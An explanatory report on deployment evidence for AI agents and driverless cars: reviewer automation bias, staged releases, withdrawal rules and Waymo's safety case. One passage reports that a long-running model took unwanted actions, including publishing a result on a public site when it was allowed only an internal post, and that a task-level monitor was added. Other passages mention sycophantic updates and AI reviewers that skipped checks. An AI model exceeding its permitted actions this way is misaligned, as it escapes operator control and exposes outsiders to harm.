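The researchers assumed that clinicians reviewing these cases would be right 90% of the time, but no clinician reviewed any of them. Combined reliability is a weighted average of the agent's accuracy on the cases it keeps and the reviewers' accuracy on the others. No agent reached 90% on the cases it kept, however few those were, so with reviewers at 90%, no system could meet a target above 90%. Even at a target of 85%, every system needed review of more than 90% of cases, partly because a safety margin required each policy to beat its target by five points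 in the first half of the data. The margin was worth having, since 95% of policies qualified with it and only 46% without it.

The table shows how the review needed for the 76% target changes with the assumption about reviewers.

| Reviewers' accuracy | Sonnet 5: cases reviewed | GPT-5.4: cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41.6% | 68.8% |
| 85% | 29.6% | 49.9% |
| 90% | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| 95% | 25.6% | 29.3% |
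| 100% | 25.6% | 27.2% |

With perfect reviewers, the difference between the two systems nearly disappears. It also shrinks if an answer counts as right only when the agent reached it without a serious procedural error, in which case the figures are 41.6% and 46.9%. The study is good evidence that equally accurate agents can need different amounts of review, but the ten-point gap holds only under one set of assumptions.

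The verdict itself is also a useful signal, alongside confidence. The researchers tried a rule that sent every "missing data" or "ambiguous" verdict to a person, along with any other answer given with low confidence. They had expected it to waste reviewers' time, but on average it sent slightly fewer cases to review than confidence alone (48.9% against 53.0%).

### Do reviewers catch the errors?

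The assumption of 90% accuracy looks optimistic when reviewers see a wrong answer before they form their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

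Refund clerks may do better or worse than radiologists. But if clerks corrected 45.5% of the errors they reviewed in the earlier example, the total correct would be about 87 out of 100. If they corrected only 19.8%, it would be 83, no better than good reviewers achieve with a random sample.

Training doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations, and these doctors scored 14 points lower than the other half after adjustment (95%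 confidence interval 8 to 20). If the whole difference came from those three cases, scores on them were about 28 points lower. Part of the difference may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the effect of bad advice, and the trial can't separate the two because it had no group working without AI.

People may also defer more to AI on some kinds of error than on others. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 Greek teachers checked a mark of 5 out of 10 on work that deserved either 8 or 2. They could see which of the student's five answers were right. When the mark was too low, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment, the average distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the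 label made no significant difference. If clerks behave like these teachers, they may be more likely to let the agent's wrong refusals stand than its wrong payments. But even teachers checking a colleague's harsh mark left nearly half of the three-point error in place, so careless checking is a bigger problem here than deference to AI.

In an experiment with 2,784 people described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if correcting it took extra work. Reviewers can also put effort into the wrong checks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error. They had run generic checks that couldn't have revealed those defects.

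In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found over-trust and four did not. All four tested experts on tasks from their own work, while many of the others used online workers who had little reason to be careful. The doctors and teachers in the newer experiments were also experts, but they judged invented cases in which no real patient or student could be harmed. Clerks who are responsible for real refunds may therefore check more carefully, at least while the agent still makes enough mistakes to keep them alert.

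### Attention when errors are rare

People miss a target more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1 in 100 did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. They found that people become quicker to conclude that nothing is there, but no worse at telling a target from its surroundings. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners showed no reliable advantage over novices.

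The share of wrong payments that clerks miss could decide whether the retailer meets its limit of one wrong payment in 1,000 requests. Suppose the agent proposes a wrong payment on 1% of requests and clerks check every one. If they miss 7% of the wrong payments, 0.7 per 1,000 requests get through, which is within the limit, but if they miss 30%, 3 per 1,000 get through, which is over it.

In these experiments, people looked for objects in images, which is different from checking a refund against a policy. Caruso and colleagues also found that smaller studies reported larger effects, a possible sign of publication bias. The effect was also stronger when people were told after every image whether they had been right, and clerks seldom get that feedback. The 30% is therefore only a warning of what might happen, but interviews about AI agents suggest the same problem. One person in *Looks Fine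 to Me* (2026) described checking the system's work at first and then becoming "mindless" once it seemed to be doing a good job.

Selective review helps here because it makes errors more common among the cases that people see. In the earlier example, half of the reviewed decisions were wrong, compared with a fifth of all decisions. Selective review may also lower the cost of keeping reviewers vigilant, which, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, rises as AI errors become rarer.

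Replacing the clerks with a second AI model might not solve the problem. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested AI reviewers on drafts, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When the reviewers had the correct error rate, all 40 looked up at least one figure and no error got through. When they were told the rate was 3%, 29 of 40 looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs reached the client with a wrong figure. Every reviewer that looked up the relevant line corrected the error, so all the failures came from not checking that line.

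### Testing the reviewers

The retailer can measure its clerks' accuracy instead of assuming it. READY calculates the lowest reviewer accuracy at which each policy still qualifies. At the 76% target, that minimum was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4, so a company unsure of its reviewers would have more room for error with Sonnet 5.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors among an agent's outputs to see whether reviewers catch them. If clerks caught 80 of 100 planted errors, the retailer could be 95% confident that they catch at least 72% of errors like those. But planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, so the retailer should copy mistakes the agent has actually made. It should also keep planted errors rare, because frequent ones would make the clerks more alert than usual. If 1 in 100 drafts contained a planted error, five clerks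 each checking 200 drafts a day would see 100 planted errors in ten working days.

The same paper recommends removing volume targets that discourage careful checking. For example, a clerk with a quota of 200 approvals a day has a reason to approve a doubtful refund. The paper also recommends keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before making their own judgement. Clerks could therefore decide each case before seeing the agent's answer, but this would use up much of the time the agent was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for large refunds. Warnings take less time but are less effective. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a general warning made non-experts less likely to copy an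 AI's mistakes in a simulated medical task, but they still made more errors than people who had no AI help.

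## When should a system be released in stages, and when withdrawn?

Some of the evidence the retailer needs, such as how customers treat a machine that pays refunds, comes only from live use. In a staged release, a company widens access only if the evidence from the previous stage is good enough.

### How fast access can grow

After *N* requests without a wrong payment, the zero-failure rule puts an upper limit of about 3/*N* on the failure rate. An agent at that limit would make about 3*m*/*N* wrong payments in the next *m* requests. If the refund agent has passed 3,000 test requests, opening it to 3,000 live ones risks about three wrong payments, and opening it to 30,000 risks about 30. If each stage has only as many requests as the tests and earlier stages combined, the risk stays at about three wrong payments per stage as long as no failures occur.

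Aviation works in a similar way. A type of aircraft may make 100 million to a billion flights in its service life, but test flights before certification may number only about 1,000. Rushby and colleagues explain why certification can still make sense. Let *p* be the probability that the software has no dangerous faults, judged from how engineers built and checked it. Let *f* be its chance of failure per flight if it does have faults. The probability of *n* flights without failure is

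*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The first term doesn't depend on the number of flights. The second shrinks as that number grows, so regulators need evidence that *f* is small, but at first only for the flights that a small fleet will make in six months. A thousand test flights can provide that evidence. The flights made in those six months then provide evidence for the next six, when the fleet is larger.

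Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini calculate how far ahead a clean record reaches in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (2022). They assume the least favourable value of *f*. The probability of no accident over a future *k* times as long as the past is then at least the smallest value, for any *x* between 0 and 1, of

[*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*],

where *x* is the chance that a faulty system would have survived the past without an accident. If *p* is 92%, a company can be 95% confident for about five times its past operation. Five self-driving trucks that run for 24 months without an accident provide 120 vehicle-months, which support 600 more. Five trucks would take ten years to use those up. If ten trucks joined the fleet every month, they would last only about 10 months, though adding three a month for the first year would stretch this to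 15.

The result depends heavily on *p*. If *p* were actually 50%, the same fivefold expansion could carry a 35% chance of an accident. The method also assumes that the vehicles and their use stay the same, and the confidence built up so far is lost after a single accident. For a language model, *p* is practically zero. But Bishop and colleagues suggest that a very simple safety monitor might have a high *p*, so the retailer could apply their method to payments that break its $200 limit.

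### The usual stages

Seven developers disclose their release stages, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Google, for example, may test a model internally, then give it to trusted outside testers, and then release it to a small portion of its users. The table shows how the retailer could proceed.

| Stage | What happens | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff pose as customers | What real customers do |
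| Silent running | The agent decides live requests, but only the old system's decisions take effect | How customers respond to the agent |
| Small share | The agent serves 1% of customers | Rare failures |
| A/B test | Chance decides which customers get the agent and which get the old system | Effects that take months to appear |
| General access | The agent serves everyone | How customers would have fared without it |

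An A/B test is a randomised trial on live users. Both versions run at the same time, so a holiday rush affects them equally. Each user should stay in one group throughout, since someone who uses both versions may carry habits from one to the other.

A developer can also stage a release by choosing who gets access first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a release in which defenders get a new AI system while attackers still have the previous one, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview as a case study. In this model, the outcome depends more on the capability gap between the two sides than on the newest system's capability. This is a reason to give defenders early access when a system can be used for attacks, but it has little relevance to a refund agent.

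### How many conversations a stage needs

Suppose a failure normally occurs in 1 of every 10,000 conversations and a new version doubles the rate. With a known old rate *p*₀ and a new rate *p*₁, a one-sided 5% test with an 80% chance of detecting the change needs about

*n* = [(1.645√*p*₀ + 0.84√*p*₁) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

conversations, or roughly 80,000. The company would expect 8 failures at the old rate and 16 at the new one. An alarm set at 13 would catch the doubling 81% of the time and give a false alarm about 6% of the time, slightly over 5% because failures come in whole numbers.

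A chatbot with a million conversations a day can collect 80,000 in eight days from 1% of its traffic. A retailer with 2,000 requests a day would need all its traffic for 40 days to collect as many, so a small first stage can't protect it from a doubling of the failure rate. It could detect a tenfold increase with about 3,000 requests, by raising the alarm at the second failure.

In an A/B test, the company must also estimate the old rate, which raises the requirement to about 185,000 conversations in each group. Failures that come in clusters raise it further. Pan and colleagues analysed how often test cars in California dropped out of self-driving mode. Waymo's monthly counts had about twice the variance that independent events would produce, and Pony AI's had about three times. If the company's failure counts had twice the variance, the test would need twice as many conversations.

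Watching many measures makes false alarms more likely. With 20 independent measures, each tested at the 5% level, a company has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm even if nothing has changed. Checking the results every day and stopping at the first bad one also raises the risk. The company should therefore choose a few measures that can halt the release and decide in advance when to check them.

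In *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), OpenAI used online experiments, which test a model with real users, as release evidence. The new ChatGPT model had done significantly worse on self-harm than its predecessor in tests with simulated, adversarial users. The online experiments showed no increase in bad responses about self-harm, so OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy. Both results could be right, because the simulated users were deliberately difficult. But OpenAI's account doesn't give the size of the experiments or the largest increase they could have missed. Without those figures, finding no increase is weak evidence about something so rare and serious.

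### Harms that staging misses

A fault can stay hidden if it affects only a few requests. If a bug raises the failure rate from 5% to 25% on 0.8% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 5.16%, and detecting that rise takes about 116,000 graded answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a bug that sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers in August 2025. Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and tries changes on small "canary" groups first, but these checks missed this bug and two others. An unrelated change on 29 August then sent more traffic to the wrong servers, and two days later the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour.

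Slow harms are even harder to detect. If customers gradually stop checking their refunds because the agent is usually right, a two-week trial won't show what this costs them. Other harms can be mistaken for success because users like the behavior that causes them. A chatbot that flatters people may win an A/B test scored by their ratings, and a refund agent that pays doubtful claims will please customers. The company has to measure whether the answers were right as well as whether people liked them.

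Some of the people harmed aren't users. A fraudster may be satisfied with an agent that refunds a purchase made on someone else's card, but the cardholder is in neither group of the A/B test. To detect this harm, the retailer would need to look at bank disputes and complaints from people who aren't users.

### Rules for withdrawal

A withdrawal rule needs a measure, a limit, someone with the authority to act and a working version to return to. For the retailer, one payment above $200 could be enough to shut the agent down, because the spending limit should have made it impossible. For ordinary wrong payments, the trigger could be eight errors in 4,000 requests. An agent with exactly the permitted error rate of 1 in 1,000 would reach that trigger about 5% of the time, and one with three times that rate would reach it 91% of the time.

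Developers shouldn't wait for severe failures to reach statistical significance before acting. If a car meets a target of fewer than one serious accident per 100 million kilometres, its chance of having one in the first 100,000 is at most about 0.1%, so one early accident is a strong sign that something is wrong. For milder failures, Pan and colleagues recommend responses that increase with the risk, from extra logging, through pausing the system or asking a person to confirm its actions, to isolating it completely.

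These rules work only if the retailer keeps good records. It needs to record how many requests the agent handled, because ten wrong payments mean little without that total, and what kind of failure occurred each time. Salako and Muhammad show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) that logs without the kind of failure can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. They also point out that when a safety monitor makes a car brake, a safe outcome doesn't prove that braking was necessary. Similarly, a customer who is wrongly refused may leave without complaining, so the records may not show the mistake, and staff should check a random sample of refusals.

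Finding a problem usually takes longer than reversing it. Anthropic introduced the server bug on 5 August, began investigating late that month after complaints increased, and deployed a fix on 4 September. Its privacy rules had limited which conversations engineers could read. Returning to an earlier version also doesn't undo what the system has already done. OpenAI could restore an older GPT-4o when an update proved too flattering, but it could not erase the advice people had received.

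### Which evidence survives an update

An update can make a system worse even after years of improvement, so evidence from earlier versions may no longer apply. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that a formula fitted to the improving trend will not reflect a bad update until the next failure.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) proposes giving old evidence partial weight, whereas companies often count all of it or discard it. In the paper's example, a self-driving car has completed 1,000 scenarios without failure in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor is 80% confident that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. The 1,000 winter scenarios then replace only about 120 summer ones. If the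 car has also completed 200 summer scenarios without failure, adding the winter evidence raises confidence that the summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 from 84% to 90%. Further winter driving adds less and less. The car's software stayed the same in this example, so the ratio doesn't apply directly to a new model.

Developers of language models mostly rely on judgement. *Scope of testing*, from the system card for OpenAI's o1, says that OpenAI carried over earlier tests for dangerous abilities because later changes were incremental and the base model was the same. For its August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI reran such tests and kept the same risk ratings. OpenAI also warned against comparing new scores with those in old system cards, because its graders and test data change. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows one risk analysis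 to cover a broad category of models instead of requiring one for each release.

A change that looks incremental can still do damage. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints in spring 2026 to three changes in its coding tool, none of which altered the model. One was an instruction to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100. It passed several weeks of internal testing, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Another change had a bug that made the tool repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning. Many staff were using a different build from the public one, and an internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce.

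Anthropic now promises to run a broad set of tests for every change to the tool's standing instructions, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable. This seems a better rule than judging whether a change is small. Automated tests take little enough effort to repeat every time. A developer can repeat more demanding tests when a change affects what they measure, or when the last result was close to a limit. If the developer already applies its strictest safeguards to a model, a slightly higher score on a dangerous ability may not change the decision.

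### Downloadable weights

A developer can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI reversed, with gpt-oss-120b, the company's open model with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but existing copies would keep working. Users can also switch off any filters that come with an open model and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

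*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes one such release, Gnani's Evon v3.3, from October 2026. Anyone can download the model's weights under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The developer recommends that companies using the model test its safety in their own language and field, moderate its inputs and outputs, log the exact version and keep human review for irreversible decisions, but it can't enforce any of this. If it found a serious fault, it could publish a corrected version but couldn't make people switch to it.

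Under the earlier formula for release decisions, a developer that can withdraw a model quickly needs less confidence that it is good before releasing it. Suppose a faulty model does $1,000 of harm a day and a good one would bring in $10,000. If the developer can withdraw the model after ten days, a bad release loses $10,000, and releasing is the better bet when the model is more than 50% likely to be good. If copies stay in use for two years, the loss is $730,000 and the model has to be almost 99% likely to be good. Some users would replace a faulty copy sooner, and open weights have other benefits, including safety research by outsiders, but the developer should still complete the earlier stages of release before publishing the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend studying partial access as a first step and testing what a model can do after deliberate tampering.

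### The dispute over learning by releasing

OpenAI once withheld its GPT-2 model because it feared misuse. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's later view that AI advances through a series of increasingly useful systems and that each one offers lessons for making the next one safe. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

The best evidence for this view comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI gave some of its staff a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model took unwanted actions that the existing tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can interrupt it. OpenAI then restored limited access and saw no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following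 weeks. No set of tests written beforehand would have been certain to include these failures.

But OpenAI learned all this without releasing the model to the public, so the episode is better evidence for limited, closely watched use than for public release. Even this limited use affected outsiders, because the model published a result on a public website when its instructions allowed only an internal post, and other people used the result before OpenAI took it down.

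Critics object that the people in the early stages take the risk while others get most of the benefit. In *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022), a talk about driverless cars, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that using accident-free testing to justify more testing exposes the public to undue risk, and he extends the objection to phased releases of updates. The earlier calculation supports him, since a company that puts *p* at 92% when it should be 50% could run a 35% risk of an accident while believing the risk was 5%. Pedestrians near the car haven't agreed to take that risk. Koopman would base each expansion on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for its stated use.

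Chatbot users at least choose the product, but they may not know they are helping to test it. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks company policies, interprets OpenAI's policy as making users "by design" part of how the company finds safety problems. Both sides can cite the Claude Code episode, in which users found faults that weeks of internal testing had missed, but paying customers had a worse product until Anthropic fixed the faults. Anthropic reset those customers' usage limits, which is reasonable compensation for lost work but would not remedy a physical injury.

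The critics are right that the value of learning can't by itself justify exposing people to a system. The evidence before each stage should show that the risk is acceptable for the people exposed in that stage, including those who never chose to take part. A refund agent can meet this standard fairly easily if the retailer tells customers the agent is new, lets them ask for a person and repays anyone the agent wrongly refuses. The developer of a self-driving car can't offer pedestrians any of these protections, so it needs much stronger evidence before the first trip on a public road.

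## How does a driverless-car company approve a new version?

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has described in unusual detail how it decides that a new version is safe enough for public roads. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) sets out twelve criteria and describes who signs off on a release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* explains that the company repeats this review before it makes a safety-relevant software update, expands into a new area or introduces a new vehicle.

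### Absence of unreasonable risk

The review has to establish an "absence of unreasonable risk". Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, take the definition from international standards. A risk is unreasonable if society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a particular context. A car can therefore pass even if some risk remains after all the safeguards. The definition doesn't include a threshold for acceptable risk, so a company needs criteria with measurable targets.

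Waymo looks for three kinds of hazard: those from the vehicle's design (such as a blind spot between sensors), from how the car drives (such as passing too close to a cyclist), and from running the service (such as an intruder getting into a car).

### The twelve criteria

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse | A risk target for each cause |
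| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Levels of risk that require action |
| Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests for each requirement | A "very low" risk from any requirement without a pass |
| Collision avoidance | Collisions and injuries in conflicts that other road users start | A model of an attentive human driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity | Human crash rates and earlier releases |
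| Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars | Target rates |
| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law | Pass marks and target rates |
| Vulnerable road users | Driving near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Targets that depend on the context |
| High severity | Performance in scenarios that could cause severe injuries | Minimum coverage and driving proficiency |
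| Conservative severity estimates | Bugs, ranked by the worst harm they could plausibly cause | Resolution of every bug in scope |
| Risk management | Gaps between how the car should behave and how it does | A "very low" risk level, with deadlines for anything above it |
| Field safety | New sources of risk in live operation | Risks that Waymo has already accepted |

In the collision-avoidance tests, another road user causes the danger, for example by running a red light. Waymo compares its car with a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger. This is a higher standard than the average driver would set, since the average driver is sometimes drunk or looking at a phone. Each scenario counts for or against the car. Each group of scenarios has its own pass mark, so good results with other vehicles can't make up for bad results with pedestrians.

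Waymo has also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided all the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but people caused these crashes, so the test can't show whether the software would make mistakes that a person wouldn't.

Waymo predicts collision rates by combining real collisions with simulations of how other events, including near misses, could have turned out. It compares the predictions with human crash rates and with earlier releases, so a version that does better than human drivers can still be judged unfavorably if it does worse than its predecessor.

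The criterion on impeded progress serves the same purpose as the limit on wrong refusals in the refund agent's release criterion. A car that stopped whenever it was in doubt would rarely hit anyone, but it would block traffic, and other drivers might run into it.

For the high-severity criterion, Waymo lists scenarios that could cause severe injuries and tracks how quickly it discovers new ones. A falling rate suggests the list is becoming more complete, but it may also mean the company is looking in the wrong places.

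The last three criteria concern how Waymo handles problems it has found. Waymo ranks a bug by its worst plausible outcome, so a near miss with a child gets urgent attention even though nobody was hurt. If a risk is still above "very low" after Waymo has tried to reduce it, the issue needs a formal review and has a deadline. When the field-safety programme finds a new danger, Waymo can suspend part or all of the service.

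### Who signs off, and on what

Favarò and colleagues don't add the twelve results together, because they think nobody can yet put such different risks on one scale. Some criteria measure how the car drives, while others measure whether staff have finished a safety analysis. Managers weigh all the results together, and no criterion takes priority. Missing one target seldom settles the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments.

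Because missing a limit doesn't automatically block a release at Waymo, managers under pressure to launch can more easily explain the result away. The process does require them to set or reconfirm the targets before each evaluation.

Approval involves three levels of staff. Each testing method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on how the new version did. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews these reports and drafts a recommendation. A Safety Board makes the final decision on both the targets and the release.

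The board also decides how to release the new version. It can exclude dense fog, introduce the software gradually, limit the fleet's total mileage or allow more miles in one city than another. Human drivers in Waymo's areas have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles. If a new version were no better than those drivers, a limit of 1 million miles would keep the expected number of such crashes to about 0.2.

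The paper gives no thresholds, and its high-severity criterion has an X in place of a percentage. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree first on what to measure and then on minimum values. The paper also gives no results for any release, so outsiders can't tell whether a version passed easily or barely, or whether the targets were strict.

Waymo also assesses its own safety. A separate team writes the safety case, and another reviewer inside the company checks it for bias. Staff can therefore challenge a weak argument, but everyone involved works for a company that benefits from a release.

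### Comparing the record with human drivers

The paper doesn't publish Waymo's predicted collision rates either, so readers can't check them against later results, as they can with some of OpenAI's forecasts. But they can compare Waymo's crash record with that of human drivers. The table covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

| Outcome | Crashes expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
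|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The crash counts follow from the reductions Waymo publishes. The intervals use the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events. They treat the human crash rate as exact, so they leave out any error in that rate.

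An earlier peer-reviewed study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles through January 2025 and found significant reductions in all three outcomes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower than the human benchmark (confidence interval 87% to 99%). The reduction is still 96% after almost five times as many miles, so the benefit has lasted as the service has grown.

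To estimate the human crash rate, Waymo divides the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes by the miles people drove. It uses passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its own cars drive most. The human rate has to count vehicles rather than crashes to be comparable, because Waymo counts its own crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles.

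Police never hear about many minor crashes, whereas Waymo has to report its own to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Waymo therefore assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes. Without that correction, its reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not correct the human figures for the other two outcomes, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

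The comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day, and the human figures include drunk drivers and old cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little, since in a study of insurance claims, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

Driverless cars also often travel empty, so they have fewer people to injure. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared the share of crashes that injured someone. It was 66% for human drivers and 28% for driverless cars, but 44% for driverless cars with someone inside. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Jang compared injuries per crash, not crashes per mile, so this doesn't mean that empty cars explain 42% of Waymo's safety benefit. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes,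 which is good evidence that its cars crash less.

Independent researchers reached the same conclusion, though with a smaller estimate. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read reports of 736 crashes involving automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They work with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from IIHS, reports 64 police-reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers.

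Collision Repair Mag reports that IIHS found Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. Waymo's own figure for injury crashes in San Francisco is 90% lower. The two San Francisco figures cover different years and kinds of crash. IIHS also used human crash rates for the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most and where people tend to crash more. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less is strong, but the size of the benefit depends on the comparison.

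Waymo doesn't report deaths separately, because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Its total mileage is still just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a test with no deaths would need.

Waymo's record also combines many versions of its software. It is good evidence that the company's approval process has usually produced safe releases, but much weaker evidence that the next release will be safe.

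### The school-bus fault

In August 2025, Waymo released software that made some of its cars drive past stopped school buses. Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses, and the new release changed how they predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

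Waymo's review covers traffic law but didn't stop this release. Field monitoring picked up the first known case of the fault on 22 September, about a week after the software reached most of the fleet. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo finished updating all 3,067 cars on 17 November. By then, police had issued 12 citations. No car had hit anyone, so the fault did not add to Waymo's crash figures.

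The violations continued after the update. The Robot Report describes a letter from the Austin school district that lists 19 violations, five of them after Waymo had assured the district that it had fixed the software. In one of the 19, a student was still in the road. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the update had worked, because most of the violations the agency knew of had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

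At least one later violation had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a bus in January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. A test of the software alone would have missed this problem, because the software had stopped correctly and the mistake was the assistant's.

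Five other vehicles passed the same bus. The software might therefore look acceptable compared with human drivers, even though passing the bus was illegal and dangerous.

### Is it enough to crash less often than people?

Koopman and Widen argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that a lower overall crash rate is necessary but not sufficient. They imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept that, despite the lower total. Waymo's record shows no such shift towards vulnerable road users as a whole. Injury crashes were 93% lower for pedestrians, 86% lower for cyclists and 82% lower for motorcyclists. But these figures don't separate children from adults or show what happens around school buses.

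Koopman and Widen's second argument is that the law shouldn't excuse a computer's negligent driving because its average is good, just as it doesn't excuse a drunk driver who runs a red light after 40 years of perfect driving. They add that US regulators usually order a recall over a specific dangerous behaviour, whatever the car's overall crash rate.

They also warn that an average can change suddenly when the same software drives every car. A careless driver endangers people near one car, but a bad update can affect a whole fleet before the company reverses it. The school-bus fault was in all 3,067 cars.

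Supporters of driverless cars worry that the public will focus too much on such failures. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state highway safety officials, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the technology by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting for much safer ones.

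These are good reasons not to withdraw a whole fleet over one fault, but a company can usually restrict the dangerous behaviour and keep most of the benefit. Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo refused because it believed its fixes were sufficient. The later violations suggest that Waymo would have been wiser to pause service, at least while school buses were running.

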